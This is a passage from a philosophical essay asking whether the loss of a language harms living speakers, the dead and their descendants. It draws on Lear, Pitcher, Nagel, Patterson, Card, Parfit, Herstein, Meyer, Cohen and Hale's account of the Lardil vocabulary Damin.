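The evidence for what Plenty Coups meant is thin. Toole, who examines how Lear handles it, notes that the chief told Linderman his story through a translator. Lear himself said in *Radical Hope Retrospective*, a University of Notre Dame interview about the book, that he had no idea what Plenty Coups really meant and had only tried to work out what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true. The book is therefore better evidence that this kind of harm is possible than that Plenty Coups suffered it.

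Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, says Lear's argument is ambiguous about whether a way of life has become impossible or unintelligible. A man whose wife has died can't live with her but still understands why he wants to, whereas a man who has fallen out of love can't understand what he ever saw in his wife. Dreyfus says both of Lear's restaurant cases are examples of impossibility, since people can still long for buffalo burgers and for restaurants. In the unintelligible case, the customer has become a crusading vegetarian and finds the idea of a buffalo burger disgusting.

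Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he meant a breakdown in practical intelligibility, and that this is easy to miss if one thinks only about theory. On this account, the Crow could still explain what counting coup was but could no longer use the idea to decide what to do on a given day.

People who can no longer live their old life can still want it back, and suffer from not having it, as long as it makes sense to them. Once it stops making sense, they no longer want it, and it becomes much harder to say what they are missing. The old life seems to have still made sense to Plenty Coups. He had fought and hunted, he talked about it at length, and he evidently still thought of it as the part of his life worth telling.

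Later events raise a different difficulty. Joseph Medicine Crow, whose father had been a boyhood friend of Plenty Coups, served with the US Army in Europe during the Second World War. According to the National Park Service's *Joseph Medicine Crow*, Crow tradition required four deeds of a war chief: touching the first enemy to fall, taking an enemy's weapon, stealing a horse from an enemy camp at night, and leading a successful war party. Medicine Crow ran into a German soldier in an alley and knocked the rifle out of his hands. He led a squad through a minefield to fetch ammunition, and he rode off with the horses of a group of Germans who were asleep at a farm. WNYC's *Joseph Medicine Crow, last Crow tribe war chief, dies at 102* reports that the White House credited him with taking fifty horses from an SS camp.

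If these deeds counted, Lear was wrong to suggest that such acts became impossible once the tribes stopped fighting each other. Lear could reply that they counted because the Crow had extended the old practice to a new kind of war, a change nobody could have made alone on the reservation in 1890. He later saw a similar extension. The Crow curator Nina Sanders spent a year fighting over how a Chicago museum should present her people, and when the exhibition opened, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups. Lear agreed, and added that Plenty Coups could never have imagined it.

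So the acts were impossible for only a generation or two, but most of the men who had built their lives around them died before any form of those acts became possible again.

### Whether later events can harm the dead

García and Plenty Coups both lived to see their loss. Many people die while their language or customs still seem safe, and their descendants give them up later. Nowak already touches on such cases by counting past speakers among those who lose the ability to act. Pushkin wrote in one poem that it would be a monument to him for as long as people spoke Russian. If Russian disappeared next century, something he intended would fail more than 250 years after his death.

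In a 1984 article, "The Misfortunes of the Dead", the philosopher George Pitcher argued that such events can harm the dead. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, sets out and criticises his argument. Pitcher first argues that the dead can be wronged. If someone makes a promise to a dying friend and breaks it after the funeral, this clearly seems to wrong the friend. Pitcher concludes that the victim must be the friend as he was when alive, whom he calls the ante-mortem person, because neither a corpse nor a person who no longer exists can be the victim.

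Pitcher then says the same about harm, which he defines as something that goes against a person's more important desires and interests. People have desires about what happens after their death, and an unfulfilled desire can harm them without their knowing it. A father whose son dies abroad has suffered a misfortune even if the news never reaches him.

Joel Feinberg had once proposed that the victim of a posthumous harm was the interest itself, which could outlive the person who had it. By 1984 he had dropped this idea and, drawing on Pitcher's article before its publication, agreed that the victim was the person as they were when alive.

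Suppose a woman cares more about passing on Emilian than about almost anything else, and dies when her granddaughter is two. The granddaughter never learns the language. On Pitcher's account, this harmed the grandmother, although she died content.

It is hard to say when such a harm happens. When the granddaughter fails to learn the language, the grandmother no longer exists. While the grandmother was alive, nothing had gone wrong yet, and a later event can't change the past. Pitcher places the harm in the grandmother's lifetime. In his view, she was harmed by the fact that her hope was going to fail, and the later event only makes it true that this was so. Similarly, if the world blew up under Ronald Reagan's successor, Reagan would already have been the second-to-last president while he was in office, though the explosion would not have changed the past. An earlier version of the Stanford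 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on death also described placing the harm during the victim's life as more promising than placing it at the time of the later event.

Hauskeller doesn't think this view works. If it was already true in the grandmother's lifetime that the language would end, he argues, then the future was fixed and the family had no choice. If it was not yet true, then only backward causation could have harmed her, and he thinks backward causation makes no sense.

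Pitcher has a fair answer to the first half of this. If the grandmother had bet a neighbour that the girl would grow up speaking Emilian, the bet would have been a losing one from the day she made it, but that would not have prevented anyone from teaching the girl. A statement about the future can be true even if what it describes is not inevitable. However, some philosophers deny that statements about an open future are true in advance, so Pitcher's account depends on a disputed view of time.

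Hauskeller's other, more fundamental objection is that the dead can be wronged but not harmed. He compares wronging someone to remembering them, which is possible after they die, and harming someone to kicking them, which isn't. On his view, someone who never finds out about their spouse's affair has been wronged but not harmed. Similarly, a man who promised his dying mother that he would teach his children her language, and then didn't bother, wronged her without harming her, though most families who change language have made no such promise.

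The comparative account of harm can't settle the disagreement, because it leaves open what makes a person well off. If a life goes better when the person's deepest wishes come true, the grandmother was worse off than she would have been, but she wasn't if all that matters is what she experienced or was able to do.

Even if Pitcher is right, fewer people are harmed than one might expect. The harm depends on what the dead wanted, and some, like Ladefoged's Dahalo father or Davis's ancestors, may not have minded the change. The view also needs a limit on how far ahead a wish can count, because every wish for a language to last for ever has failed or will fail, including that of any Roman who hoped people would always speak Latin at home. A wish that one's grandchildren will speak the language is a better candidate, since it is more likely to be central to a person's life.

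On this account, later events can also benefit the dead. Plenty Coups told his people of a dream that foretold the end of their old life but promised that they would survive if they learned by watching others, as the chickadee does. He urged young Crow to go to university so that white people could not use their learning against the Crow. Lear called this "radical hope", because Plenty Coups hoped for a good life that he did not yet have the concepts to describe. If Pitcher is right, Medicine Crow's master's degree and Sanders's exhibition made Plenty Coups's life go better than he knew.

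### What the descendants never had

None of these arguments extends easily to a great-grandchild. Nowak's last speaker is cut off from people who once understood her, but a child who has only ever spoken English has plenty of people who understand every nuance of what they say. Plenty Coups lost the ideas by which he had judged his own life, but a child born in London has never judged anything by the customs of an Apennine village. Pitcher's grandmother had a hope that failed, while her great-grandchild may have no wish about the matter.

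Taylor says that the demoralisation that follows the end of a culture can spread to the next generation through drinking, violence at home and children dropping out of school. This would harm descendants through the conditions they grow up in, whether or not they miss the old way of life.

These arguments may even favour a faster shift to the dominant language. Nowak acknowledges that if harm to individual speakers were all that mattered, the best policy might be to help communities shift sooner, so that fewer people end up with no one to talk to. Parents who did so would spare their children García's position. Whether they would also deprive their children of something depends on whether people can be worse off for lacking a language they never spoke.

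## The view that descendants are harmed without knowing it

People can be worse off for lacking a language they never spoke only if something can be bad for a person who doesn't mind it. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Death* (1970), thought that many things can be. He imagined a man whose friends betray him and laugh at him behind his back but treat him politely to his face, so that he never finds out. Nagel thought the betrayal was still bad for the man, despite the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. He argued that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad for them, and that it would be strange if the unhappiness made it bad.

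Hauskeller, who thinks that an undiscovered affair wrongs a spouse without harming them, would presumably say the same about this man. Betrayal is a poor test of whether people can be harmed without knowing it, because it combines a wrong with a loss. Nagel's other main example involves no wrong. A brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a carer satisfies his few remaining desires, so he has no worries. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune for the man himself as well as for his family.

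It is harder to say exactly whom they pity. A three-month-old baby is in much the same condition, and nobody feels sorry for the baby. Nagel answers that good and bad fortune belong to a person with a history and a range of possibilities, so a person's state at one moment doesn't settle how he has fared. The injured man's misfortune is the gap between how he is and how he could have been. For a similar reason, Nagel thought that a man who spends his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants has wasted it, however much he enjoys himself.

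The injured adult once had what he lost, while a great-grandchild never had the old language. But Nagel's reasoning also applies to a child injured the day after birth, who never knows anything else, because the injury cuts off the life the child would have led. So a person can lose out on something without ever having had it. The two losses differ in size, however, because the injured child misses most of what makes a human life good, whereas a child who grows up speaking English instead of Emilian develops normally.

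People also tend to adjust their preferences to what they can get, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. A descendant's contentment is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

However, lacking something good is not enough for harm, since everyone lacks thousands of languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Superman's powers, which would be useful to anyone, though it would be silly to complain of being harmed by not having them. Its rough test is whether an event ensures that someone will lack a good they would otherwise have had. By this test, a girl in London whose grandmother speaks Emilian may be worse off because she doesn't speak Emilian, but not because she doesn't speak Finnish.

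Nagel raised a difficulty about how close a possibility has to be for missing it to count as a misfortune. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and he thought it would not be one for a human being if everyone were naturally blind. A child living with a fluent grandmother could easily have learned her language, but that possibility is much more remote for someone born four generations later in a city where nobody speaks it. Speaking only English is normal among everyone that person knows.

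### What descendants miss and what they gain

Descendants may miss out on conversations with their grandparents, the letters and books their ancestors wrote, the songs they sang, and a place in a community that speaks the language. Some of these goods last longer than others.

Of the things people lose with a language, talk with grandparents is probably the most valuable, but its loss is also the first to stop mattering. The children of Korean plantation workers in Hawaii could not speak fully even with their parents. A few generations later, though, the grandparents have grown up speaking English, and it is the only language anyone in the family wants to talk in.

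Letters and songs stay out of reach for much longer. A woman who finds a box of her great-grandmother's letters can pay someone to translate them, and from a good translation she will learn who was ill and what the harvest was like. She may not learn that her great-grandmother was teasing a sister, if the teasing depended on the choice of a word.

How much a language matters to someone's place in the community depends on whether other people speak it. While a village still speaks its old language, someone who can't speak it is something of an outsider. Once the whole village has changed languages, nobody is left out for this reason. The descendants may still have lost something, but only by comparison with a village that had kept the language.

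How much the children lose therefore depends on whether we ask about one family's decision to stop speaking the language or every family's. If one couple had kept speaking Ubykh at home after every other family had stopped, their children could have used it with each other and almost nobody else, so stopping might have deprived them of very little. If all the families had kept speaking it, the same children might have had neighbours who spoke Ubykh, stories told in it and perhaps a school that used it. Each family can be right that its own decision makes little difference to its children, even though the children together lose a great deal.

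Anyone who claims that descendants are harmed on balance has to weigh these losses against the gains. As with the Dahalo father's sons, the benefits of the dominant language count in favour of dropping the old one only if the child could not have learned both. If the child could have, the gains from dropping the old language are the effort saved and any trouble avoided, such as punishment at school.

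If fluent parents could easily have passed on the language and there were still people to speak it with, the child has therefore probably lost more than it gained. The loss may be modest, since some children would have found little use for the language as adults or would have stopped using it anyway. The balance is less clear for a descendant who would have needed years of lessons.

### Whether being cut off from one's forebears is itself a harm

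Some writers would object to weighing losses against gains in this way, because they think being cut off from one's ancestors is bad in itself, whatever one gets in exchange. They can draw on the idea of natal alienation, which the sociologist Orlando Patterson used in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) to explain how slaves differed from other people under someone's power.

A natally alienated person has lost the ties of birth to both ancestors and descendants. American slaves had partners and children whom they loved, but the law did not recognise their unions as marriages or give them any right to keep their children, and owners could sell any family member away. Patterson called the slave a "genealogical isolate" and distinguished between having a past, which even sticks and stones have, and having a heritage. People have a heritage when they can use their ancestors' experience to make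 sense of their own lives. Slaves tried to do this, but they had to overcome their masters, the law and the patrols.

The effects could outlast slavery. The historian Michael Craton recorded the oral history of people whose ancestors had been slaves on the Worthy Park plantation in Jamaica, and found that their knowledge of their families and history did not go back very far.

In *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), the philosopher Claudia Card applied the idea to the descendants of genocide survivors. In her view, genocide differs from other mass murder because it destroys the relationships within and between generations that give people an identity and give their lives meaning. Survivors may then be socially dead, and their descendants natally alienated, because they can no longer build on earlier generations' traditions, projects and languages.

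This can happen without killing. The United Nations definition of genocide includes forcibly moving a group's children to another group, if the aim is to destroy the group. Card acknowledged that such children might seem to exchange one social identity for another. She answered that their parents still suffer a loss, and that the children may never settle into their new lives. The second point is true of many children, but it doesn't explain what is wrong when a child settles happily and never misses the old life.

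Card disagreed with the philosopher Laurence Thomas about how far the idea extends. Thomas argued that American slavery natally alienated its victims but that the Holocaust did not natally alienate Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism survived it. Others pointed out that whole Yiddish-speaking communities were gone and that the language was disappearing. Thomas replied that the Nazis had attacked these people as Jews, and that the Jews as a whole had survived.

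Card thought Thomas was asking about the wrong thing. A tradition can survive in New York while a woman who lost her family and whole village in Poland has nobody to practise it with. A person can know about a heritage, or even remember it, without having a living connection to it.

She was more cautious about Jewish children whom Christian families hid and raised as Christians. They need not be socially dead, she wrote, even if they are cut off from the religion they were born into. She saw some degree of social death in those who had been closely connected to their old religion and never formed such a connection to the new one. That doesn't describe a great-grandchild who has only ever lived in English and has English-speaking family and friends, or Davis, who grew up with Hebrew instead of Yiddish. Social death much better describes children who grow up in a community that has lost its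 old customs and found little to replace them.

The slaves Patterson described were also not free to make use of their past, whereas most great-grandchildren of immigrants can look up their relatives and take a language course. In *Genocide is social death* (2012), Card listed self-chosen isolation among the causes of social death, so she did not think force was essential. But even without force, a socially dead person has to lack living connections to other people, and someone who has lost an ancestral language can still have those.

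Patterson himself did not think a break with the past was wholly bad. In an interview quoted in Francis's *Orlando Patterson and the Novel Jamaican 1960s*, he described exile as a creative possibility for people of African descent in the Caribbean, who could draw on both Africa and Europe and go beyond both. He "saw possibilities with the break from history." He was not excusing slavery, but if such a break can open up possibilities as well as close them, being cut off from one's forebears can't always be a pure loss.

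### The non-identity problem

A more serious objection applies even if the old language would have been very good for its speakers' descendants. On the comparative account, an event harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, but many descendants would never have been born without the events that ended their family's language. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty, the non-identity problem, famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

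Consider two people who speak only English:

- Anna was born in London to parents who spoke Emilian to her. When she was two, they decided to use only English at home, and she soon forgot what Emilian she knew.
- Daniel's great-grandparents came from two peoples with different languages. A government forced both peoples off their land and onto the same reserve, where the couple met. They brought up their children in English, the only language they shared, and the family has spoken it ever since.

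Anna was already alive when her parents changed language. If they had carried on speaking Emilian, the same girl would have grown up speaking it. One can therefore compare how well her life goes with how well it would have gone:

Anna's life with English only < Anna's life with English and Emilian

If this is true, the change harmed her, even if she never gives it a thought.

For Daniel, the corresponding comparison would be:

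Daniel's life after the removal < Daniel's life without the removal

But without the removal, Daniel's great-grandparents would almost certainly never have met, and he would not exist, so there is no other life of his to compare with the one he has. Other people would have been born instead, and they might well have spoken one of the old languages. Daniel has not lost what they would have enjoyed, because they are different people.

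Parfit called a choice like the one Anna's parents made a same-people choice, because the same people exist whichever way it goes. The removal was a different-people choice, and philosophers disagree about whether such a choice can benefit the people who exist because of it. Some think that existing can be better for a person than never existing, so the removal benefited Daniel as long as his life is worth living. Others think that no such comparison is possible, so the removal neither harmed nor benefited him. Nagel makes a similar point in his essay when he discusses Beethoven, whose having no children may have been sad for him or for the world but was no misfortune for the children he never had.

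In *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals* (2009), the legal philosopher Ori Herstein cites a writer who used this reasoning to conclude that slavery did not harm the descendants of slaves. Herstein found the conclusion wrong and offensive, but thought it needed a proper answer.

The problem does not excuse the removal. The people whom the government drove from their land already existed, and it plainly harmed them.

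The problem also arises where no force was involved. Suppose a village woman moves to London in 1950 and chooses to speak English to her children. If she had spoken Emilian instead, her daughter might have had different friends and married someone else. Even if her daughter had married the same man, a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. Herstein notes that the effects of any event spread in this way, so that over time it determines who is born in more and more cases. According to a note in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some future people will probably exist whatever we do, though this is less plausible for public policy. The great-grandchild of someone who changed languages would be unlikely to have existed without the change.

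The same difficulty arises when parents squander a child's inheritance before the child is born. The child can complain only if the same child would have been born had the parents kept the money.

Whether Daniel can complain therefore depends on which event he is complaining about. The removal happened long before he was born, but his parents were making decisions while he was growing up. If an old woman down the road still spoke his great-grandmother's language and offered to teach him, and his parents refused, his life after the refusal can be compared with the life the same boy would have had if they had accepted. In this respect, he is in the same position as Anna.

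### Each generation's failure to put things right

In 2005, the philosopher George Sher used this feature of later events to answer the non-identity problem. The political philosopher Lukas Meyer makes a similar argument in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*. Suppose the government owed the people it removed some form of repair, such as land or schools in their own languages, and never provided it. Their children were then worse off than they should have been, so the government owed the children something too. It failed to provide that as well, and the same happened in each generation down to Daniel, with each failure affecting someone who already existed.

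Lambrecht (2024) observes that the non-identity problem arises in debates about reparations only if the reparations have to be for the original wrong. This argument avoids the problem by relying on later wrongs. If the government had built the schools before Daniel was conceived, his parents would have led different lives and probably had different children. So Daniel can complain only about what the government failed to do after he was conceived, for instance if it offered him no lessons as a child.

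Meyer accepts that such claims usually weaken over the generations, as the descendants' circumstances come to depend more on what they and their parents have done. He thinks the claims of Palestinian refugees' descendants remain strong, because most of these descendants are children or grandchildren of the people expelled. With language, claims can weaken even faster. If Daniel's grandparents and parents had turned down free lessons, it would be hard to say how much of his loss was still the government's doing.

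Herstein was not satisfied with this answer either. He thought it put the harm in the wrong place, since descendants usually complain about what was done to their ancestors, not only about a later failure to make up for it. It also fails to explain why descendants have a special claim. A shopkeeper to whom the previous generation owed money might also have benefited if that generation had received its due, but the shopkeeper is not a victim of the removal in the way that Daniel might be.

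His remaining objection, which is particularly relevant to language, is that some wrongs do no damage until much later and may skip the generations in between. Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, gives the example of climate change, since early emissions harm people born long afterwards. A language shift can work the same way. The middle generation may speak both languages and live good lives, so nobody owes them anything for a loss they haven't suffered. If their grandchildren are the first to miss out, no chain of unmet obligations connects the grandchildren to the original wrong.

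Sher's answer also doesn't help when nobody did anything wrong. If the woman who moved to London just wanted her children to do well at school, there was no debt to pass down.

### Harm through the group

Herstein himself argues that people can be harmed through what happens to a group they belong to. A group such as a people can outlive all its present members, so it can still exist after a removal that changes which individuals are born. One can therefore judge whether losing its language left the group worse off by comparing it with how it would have been had it kept the language.

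This doesn't yet show that Daniel is harmed, because a group can be worse off without any particular member being worse off. Herstein believes that only individuals matter morally in their own right, so he has to explain how harm to the group harms its members.

Herstein's account relies on attachments that help make people who they are. Suppose a woman thinks of herself above all as a member of a people whose language has one elderly speaker left. On Herstein's view, the decline of the language is bad for her simply because of who she is, just as a family scandal may be bad for someone who had no part in it. Only important matters count. Damage to a university's reputation may be bad for a former student who is strongly attached to the university, but a change to its cafeteria menu is not. Herstein counts the erosion of a culture as serious enough.

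He calls this constitutive harm and argues that benefits elsewhere in a person's life can't cancel it. Normally, one judges whether an event harmed someone by adding up its good and bad effects. But the woman who enjoys the benefits of being alive is already someone for whom her people's loss is bad, and the benefits don't change that unless she becomes a very different person.

This shows at most that the harm remains alongside the benefits, not that the woman is worse off overall. Herstein accepts that one event can harm a person in this way and still benefit her on balance. Constitutive harm alone is therefore not enough to show that descendants are worse off on balance.

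Herstein also says that not every member of a group has the right kind of attachment, and that people don't always choose their attachments. He gives the example of a Jewish boy whom a Catholic family in Poland hides during the Second World War and brings up as a Catholic. Learning where he came from may change who he is, because being Jewish matters so much in the society around him, whereas learning that his birth parents had red hair would not. A Londoner who discovers that her great-grandmother spoke Emilian is probably closer to the red hair case. She may be curious, but few people will treat her differently because of it.

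On this account, constitutive harm ends if people's identity changes enough, as it does when cultural assimilation is complete. A government that crushes a language therefore goes on harming the speakers' descendants if they keep a strong sense of belonging to their people. The uncomfortable consequence is that if the government destroys that sense of belonging too, there may eventually be nobody left for it to harm in this way.

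The philosopher David Heyd (2024), in *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice*, objects that the non-identity problem applies to groups too, since some groups exist only because of the wrong. His main example is African Americans, who would not exist as a group without the slave trade. Daniel's reserve raises the same problem if its two peoples merged into a new community there, because the removal would then have created that community and can't have left it worse off.

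Herstein had anticipated this. Slavery lasted for centuries, so even if its early years created the group, its later years could harm a group that already existed. Similarly, if officials at the reserve later punished children for speaking either language at school, they could harm the new community that the removal had created. This is a good answer to Heyd's point about how groups begin, but it attributes the harm to the later wrongs, not to the removal itself.

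Heyd also argues that groups change, and that present-day members are attached to their group as it is now rather than as it was when the wrong took place. Most Irish people today grew up speaking English, and much of the Ireland they are attached to, including many of its novels, songs and jokes, is in English. Their identity has a lot to do with English, so it is not obvious that this identity makes the decline of Irish bad for them.

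Other philosophers emphasise what stays the same. Butt (2006) describes nations as historically continuous bodies and thinks any plausible definition of a nation must include this continuity. Herstein also accepts that a people can adopt a new language and remain the same people, as long as there are enough similarities, causal links and shared memories. But even if Ireland is the same nation as it was in 1700, that doesn't tell us what its members care about now. Herstein's account seems right for those who feel strongly that Irish is their own language even though they can barely speak it, but others are proud to be Irish and never think about the language.

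### Falling below a decent standard

Meyer has another answer. Alongside the usual account of harm, which compares how a person is with how they would otherwise have been, he proposes that an action can also harm a person by causing their life to fall below some specified standard. His example is Robert, a present-day descendant of people who were kidnapped in Africa and enslaved. Robert would not exist without the kidnapping, so it did not make him worse off than he would have been. But it has harmed him if its effects have left him below the standard.

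This avoids the non-identity problem because one can judge whether Robert is harmed without comparing his life to never having existed. One needs to know only how his life is going, what the standard is and what caused him to fall below it.

Whether language loss harms descendants depends largely on where the standard is set. If the standard is decent health, safety, education and a range of worthwhile things to do, speaking only a dominant language won't keep most descendants from meeting it. Some people in communities that lost their language don't have decent health or safety, but these communities often lost land and income too. Surveys and health studies would be needed to show whether losing the language contributed.

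If a decent life had to include a living connection with one's forebears, Daniel might fall below the standard even if he is healthy and happy. But setting the standard there assumes what the argument was meant to show, that a life without such a connection is seriously lacking. Patterson's concept of natal alienation would provide a better standard, because a person whom others prevent from having any recognised family or community plainly lacks something everyone needs, though it would not count most descendants of a gradual language shift as harmed.

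A standard used alone also gives odd results. Anna may have lost a good deal through her parents' decision, but the standard would not count her as harmed if her life is still far above any reasonable minimum. Meyer avoids this by keeping the usual comparison for people like Anna and adding the standard for people like Robert.

### Which descendants are harmed

The case for harm is strong for some descendants, disputed for others and very weak for the rest:

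| Descendant | What one can compare their life with | Whether the loss harms them |
|---|---|---|
| A child whose fluent parents stop using the language with them | The same child growing up with both languages | Probably, if there were still people to speak it with and keeping it was easy |
| A great-grandchild whom someone could have taught as a child | The same child after lessons | Possibly, though the lessons might have cost more than they were worth |
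| A great-grandchild strongly attached to a people that is worse off for the loss | The same people with its language | Yes for Herstein, though Heyd doubts that the comparison works |
| A great-grandchild whose life is very poor partly because of the loss | A decent standard of life | Yes for Meyer, if the evidence supports the link |
| A great-grandchild with a good life, no such attachment and nobody to learn from | Nothing | No |

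Parents make the choice again with every child, so the top row also covers a child born years after the community began to shift, as long as the parents still speak the old language. The row includes many people who would say they don't mind. An adult who answered her grandmother in English for twenty years may have no regrets and still have missed conversations she would have enjoyed.

The bottom row probably includes nearly everyone, for at least one language. Most people alive today probably descend from speakers of languages that vanished unrecorded. They have nothing to learn those languages from and no surviving people to feel attached to, and most of them could not have been born if history had gone differently. If the loss of those languages is a pity, it is hard to see how that could be because it made the descendants' lives worse.

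## The view that something of value is lost even if no person is harmed

Someone can regret the end of a forgotten language without thinking it left anyone worse off. They may think that the language was good in itself and that the world is poorer without it. This view avoids the non-identity problem because it compares a world with the language to one without it, and the two worlds don't need to contain the same people.

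Some philosophers deny that anything can be bad unless it is bad for someone. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued against this view by describing two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was better for the beautiful one to exist. Readers still disagree about this case. The claim that something of value is lost when a language dies, even if no person is harmed, is easier to defend because a language exists only where people use it. It requires believing that a language can be worth more than the benefits its speakers get from it, but not that anything has value in a world without people.

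### Cohen's reason for keeping things

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. If a town could demolish a fine old church to build a slightly better one, someone who wants as much value as possible should agree. Cohen would keep the old church unless the new one were much better.

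Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, distinguishes three reasons for this bias. The church may have personal value for a couple who married there. It also has particular value as the very thing it is. The third reason is that people should accept some of what they find in the world as given instead of treating everything as material to reshape. When a loss is unfelt, nobody has a personal tie to what was lost, so the case for regret rests mainly on particular value.

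Bader expresses the trade-off as a formula. If the existing thing has value x, its replacement would have value y, and Δ(x) is the extra weight for what already exists, then people should replace it only if:

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose the old church is worth 10 and the extra weight is 3. A new church worth 12 wouldn't justify demolishing it, but one worth 14 would. Cohen admitted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", since the town may turn down a better church to keep the one it has.

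One of Bader's objections is that the new church, worth 12, also gets extra weight once it exists, say another 3. Looking back, the town has lost 13 and gained 15, so people who were right to oppose the plan should now be glad it went ahead. Bader treats this as a flaw, but something similar happens between generations after a language shift. Smith Galer's grandmother had reason to keep Emilian, and a great-grandchild whose jokes and friendships are all in English has the same kind of reason to keep English. So Cohen's principle has a shifting baseline too. Bader thinks a more promising view is that existing things have a status people should respect, rather than extra value to add up. On that view, a good replacement doesn't make up for a failure to respect what was there before.

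Languages also differ from churches in a way that makes Cohen's view easier to defend. English already existed and would have survived without one more London family, so nobody had to give up Emilian to create it. The family could have kept both languages, so a defender of Emilian has to show only that keeping it was worth the effort.

Other philosophers explain Cohen's intuition differently, and their explanations have different implications for unfelt losses. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many such cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A language that took many generations to develop would then be hard to replace, even if no one missed it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason for conserving things to people's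 attachments, which are painful to break. If Quigley is right, this reason to keep Emilian disappears when the last person attached to it dies. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours "object-affecting conservatism", which, as its name suggests, concerns what happens to the valuable thing itself. The reason to keep a language could then remain after everyone who cared about it had died.

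The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts instead from what it means to value something. He observes that people who are attached to a project or relationship are generally committed to seeing it flourish and last. It would be odd for a woman to say that she treasured Emilian but saw no reason to keep it going. This explains why speakers' grief makes sense, but it doesn't commit a great-grandchild who has never valued the language to preserving it. People can also recognise that something is valuable without valuing it themselves, just as most people would agree that Finnish is a fine language but never do anything to support it.

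### The linguists' case for diversity

In the 1992 essays to which Ladefoged replied, Krauss called any language "a supreme achievement of a uniquely human collective genius". He asked whether people should mourn Eyak, an Alaskan language with two elderly speakers, any less than the panda or the California condor. Official lists at the time counted 7.4 percent of mammal species and 2.7 percent of bird species as endangered or threatened. Krauss thought the coming century could bring the death or doom of 90 percent of languages, but the losses recorded since then have been much slower than he projected.

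These figures show how much might disappear, but not that it is valuable. Hale gave an example that better shows its value. The Lardil people of Mornington Island, in northern Australia, had a second vocabulary called Damin, which men learned at an advanced stage of initiation. A man had to use it with everyone involved in his initiation until he had repaid a ritual debt to them. Speakers kept the grammar of ordinary Lardil but replaced every word with one from Damin.

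Damin had fewer than 200 words, so a person could in principle learn it in a day, yet speakers could use it to express almost any idea because the words were extremely general. Lardil has 19 pronouns, whereas Damin had one word for any group that includes the speaker and another for any group that doesn't. One verb covered eating, giving, stealing, speaking and most other actions, and another covered harmful ones such as biting and cutting. Damin was more specific where necessary. It had five words for kin rather than a tidier four, because with four, speakers could not have distinguished the cousins they preferred to marry from those who were the alternative.

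The mission that ran the island banned initiation early in the twentieth century, so no more men learned Damin. The last fluent user died some years before Hale wrote. Hale thought most of the people who destroyed Damin never knew it existed. A reader with no connection to the Lardil can see how clever it was and be sorry it is gone, without first asking who is worse off.

Damin is a favourable example, since few vocabularies are so ingenious. A sceptic could also say that Hale's description preserves what was most valuable about it. Hale answered that a record shows what Damin was but not what the Lardil would have done with it. They might have dropped it, which he said would have been their business, or developed it into something greater.

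Hale also valued the variety of languages. In Hopi, by his account, determiners (words like "this") separate one from more than one, while verbs separate one or two from larger groups. A plural determiner with a verb for one or two therefore means exactly two. Someone who knew only English would assume that grammar just separates one from more than one. Such variety matters to linguists, but Nowak argues that the needs of science can't fully explain why losing a language matters, because something significant would disappear even if we knew in advance that the language had nothing to teach linguists.

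### Why few people mourn Chaucer's English

Davis finds the comparison between languages and great works of art appealing but raises a problem for it. The English of Chaucer, who died in 1400, was a cultural treasure too, and it is as different from any language spoken today as many endangered languages are. Davis asks, as a real question, whether we should weep for it or try to revive it. Few people weep for it, so either they are overlooking a great loss or the disappearance of a way of speaking isn't always bad in itself.

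A similar objection to Nowak is that any change in a language makes some speech acts impossible. He accepts that every change loses something of value but says that some losses matter much more than others. A young Londoner at a formal event may find that an upper-class neighbour misses half of what his choice of words conveys, but he can go home and talk to his friends, whereas Amadeo García García has no one left who understands Taushiro. Two English speakers from different backgrounds also have far more in common than not, and each can learn the other's way of speaking by listening.

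This is a good answer as far as speakers are concerned. The language changed slowly, so people who spoke like Chaucer presumably always had others around who understood them. But Davis's objection is about the value of the language, and Chaucer's English still disappeared from everyday speech, even if its loss hurt no one. Nowak acknowledges in a note that his argument leaves out a sense in which everyone loses something when the world has fewer ways of expressing things.

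A better reason not to mourn Chaucer's English is that it has a successor. Each generation learned English from the one before and changed only some of it, and a modern reader can still follow much of Chaucer with notes. Turkish, by contrast, is not a later form of Ubykh. English has survived its changes much as a person survives growing up. Parents may miss the toddler their daughter used to be, but they don't think anyone has died. If English is one continuing thing, nobody destroyed it, and Cohen's principle gives no reason for regret.

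The boundaries are vague, however. Davis points out that we can't use mutual understanding to decide where one language stops and another starts, because speaker A may understand B, and B may understand C, when A can't understand C. The same is true of speakers in different centuries. Patten discusses a related criticism, that theories of multiculturalism treat cultures as more definite and bounded than they are. But a vague boundary can still separate clear cases. Middle English clearly developed into modern English, even though nobody can name the year it ended.

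Hale's concern for variety also withstands the objection, because the number of languages went up when Latin turned into French, Italian and Spanish. He wrote that "a living tradition implies change", and his main aim was to protect the conditions in which different traditions can develop, rather than to keep each one as it was.

If variety were all that mattered, though, a committee could make up for the loss of Ubykh by inventing another language. Davis cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks that no one has strong feelings about preserving invented languages and concludes that we value a language only if it has the right kind of history. Davis is not so sure, because Esperanto is about 140 years old and has native speakers and a literature. Damin is an even better counterexample, because Hale thought it looked invented and the Lardil attributed it to a legendary figure named Kalthad.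 A language may be hard to replace because of what people have done with it, however it began.

### Speed and control

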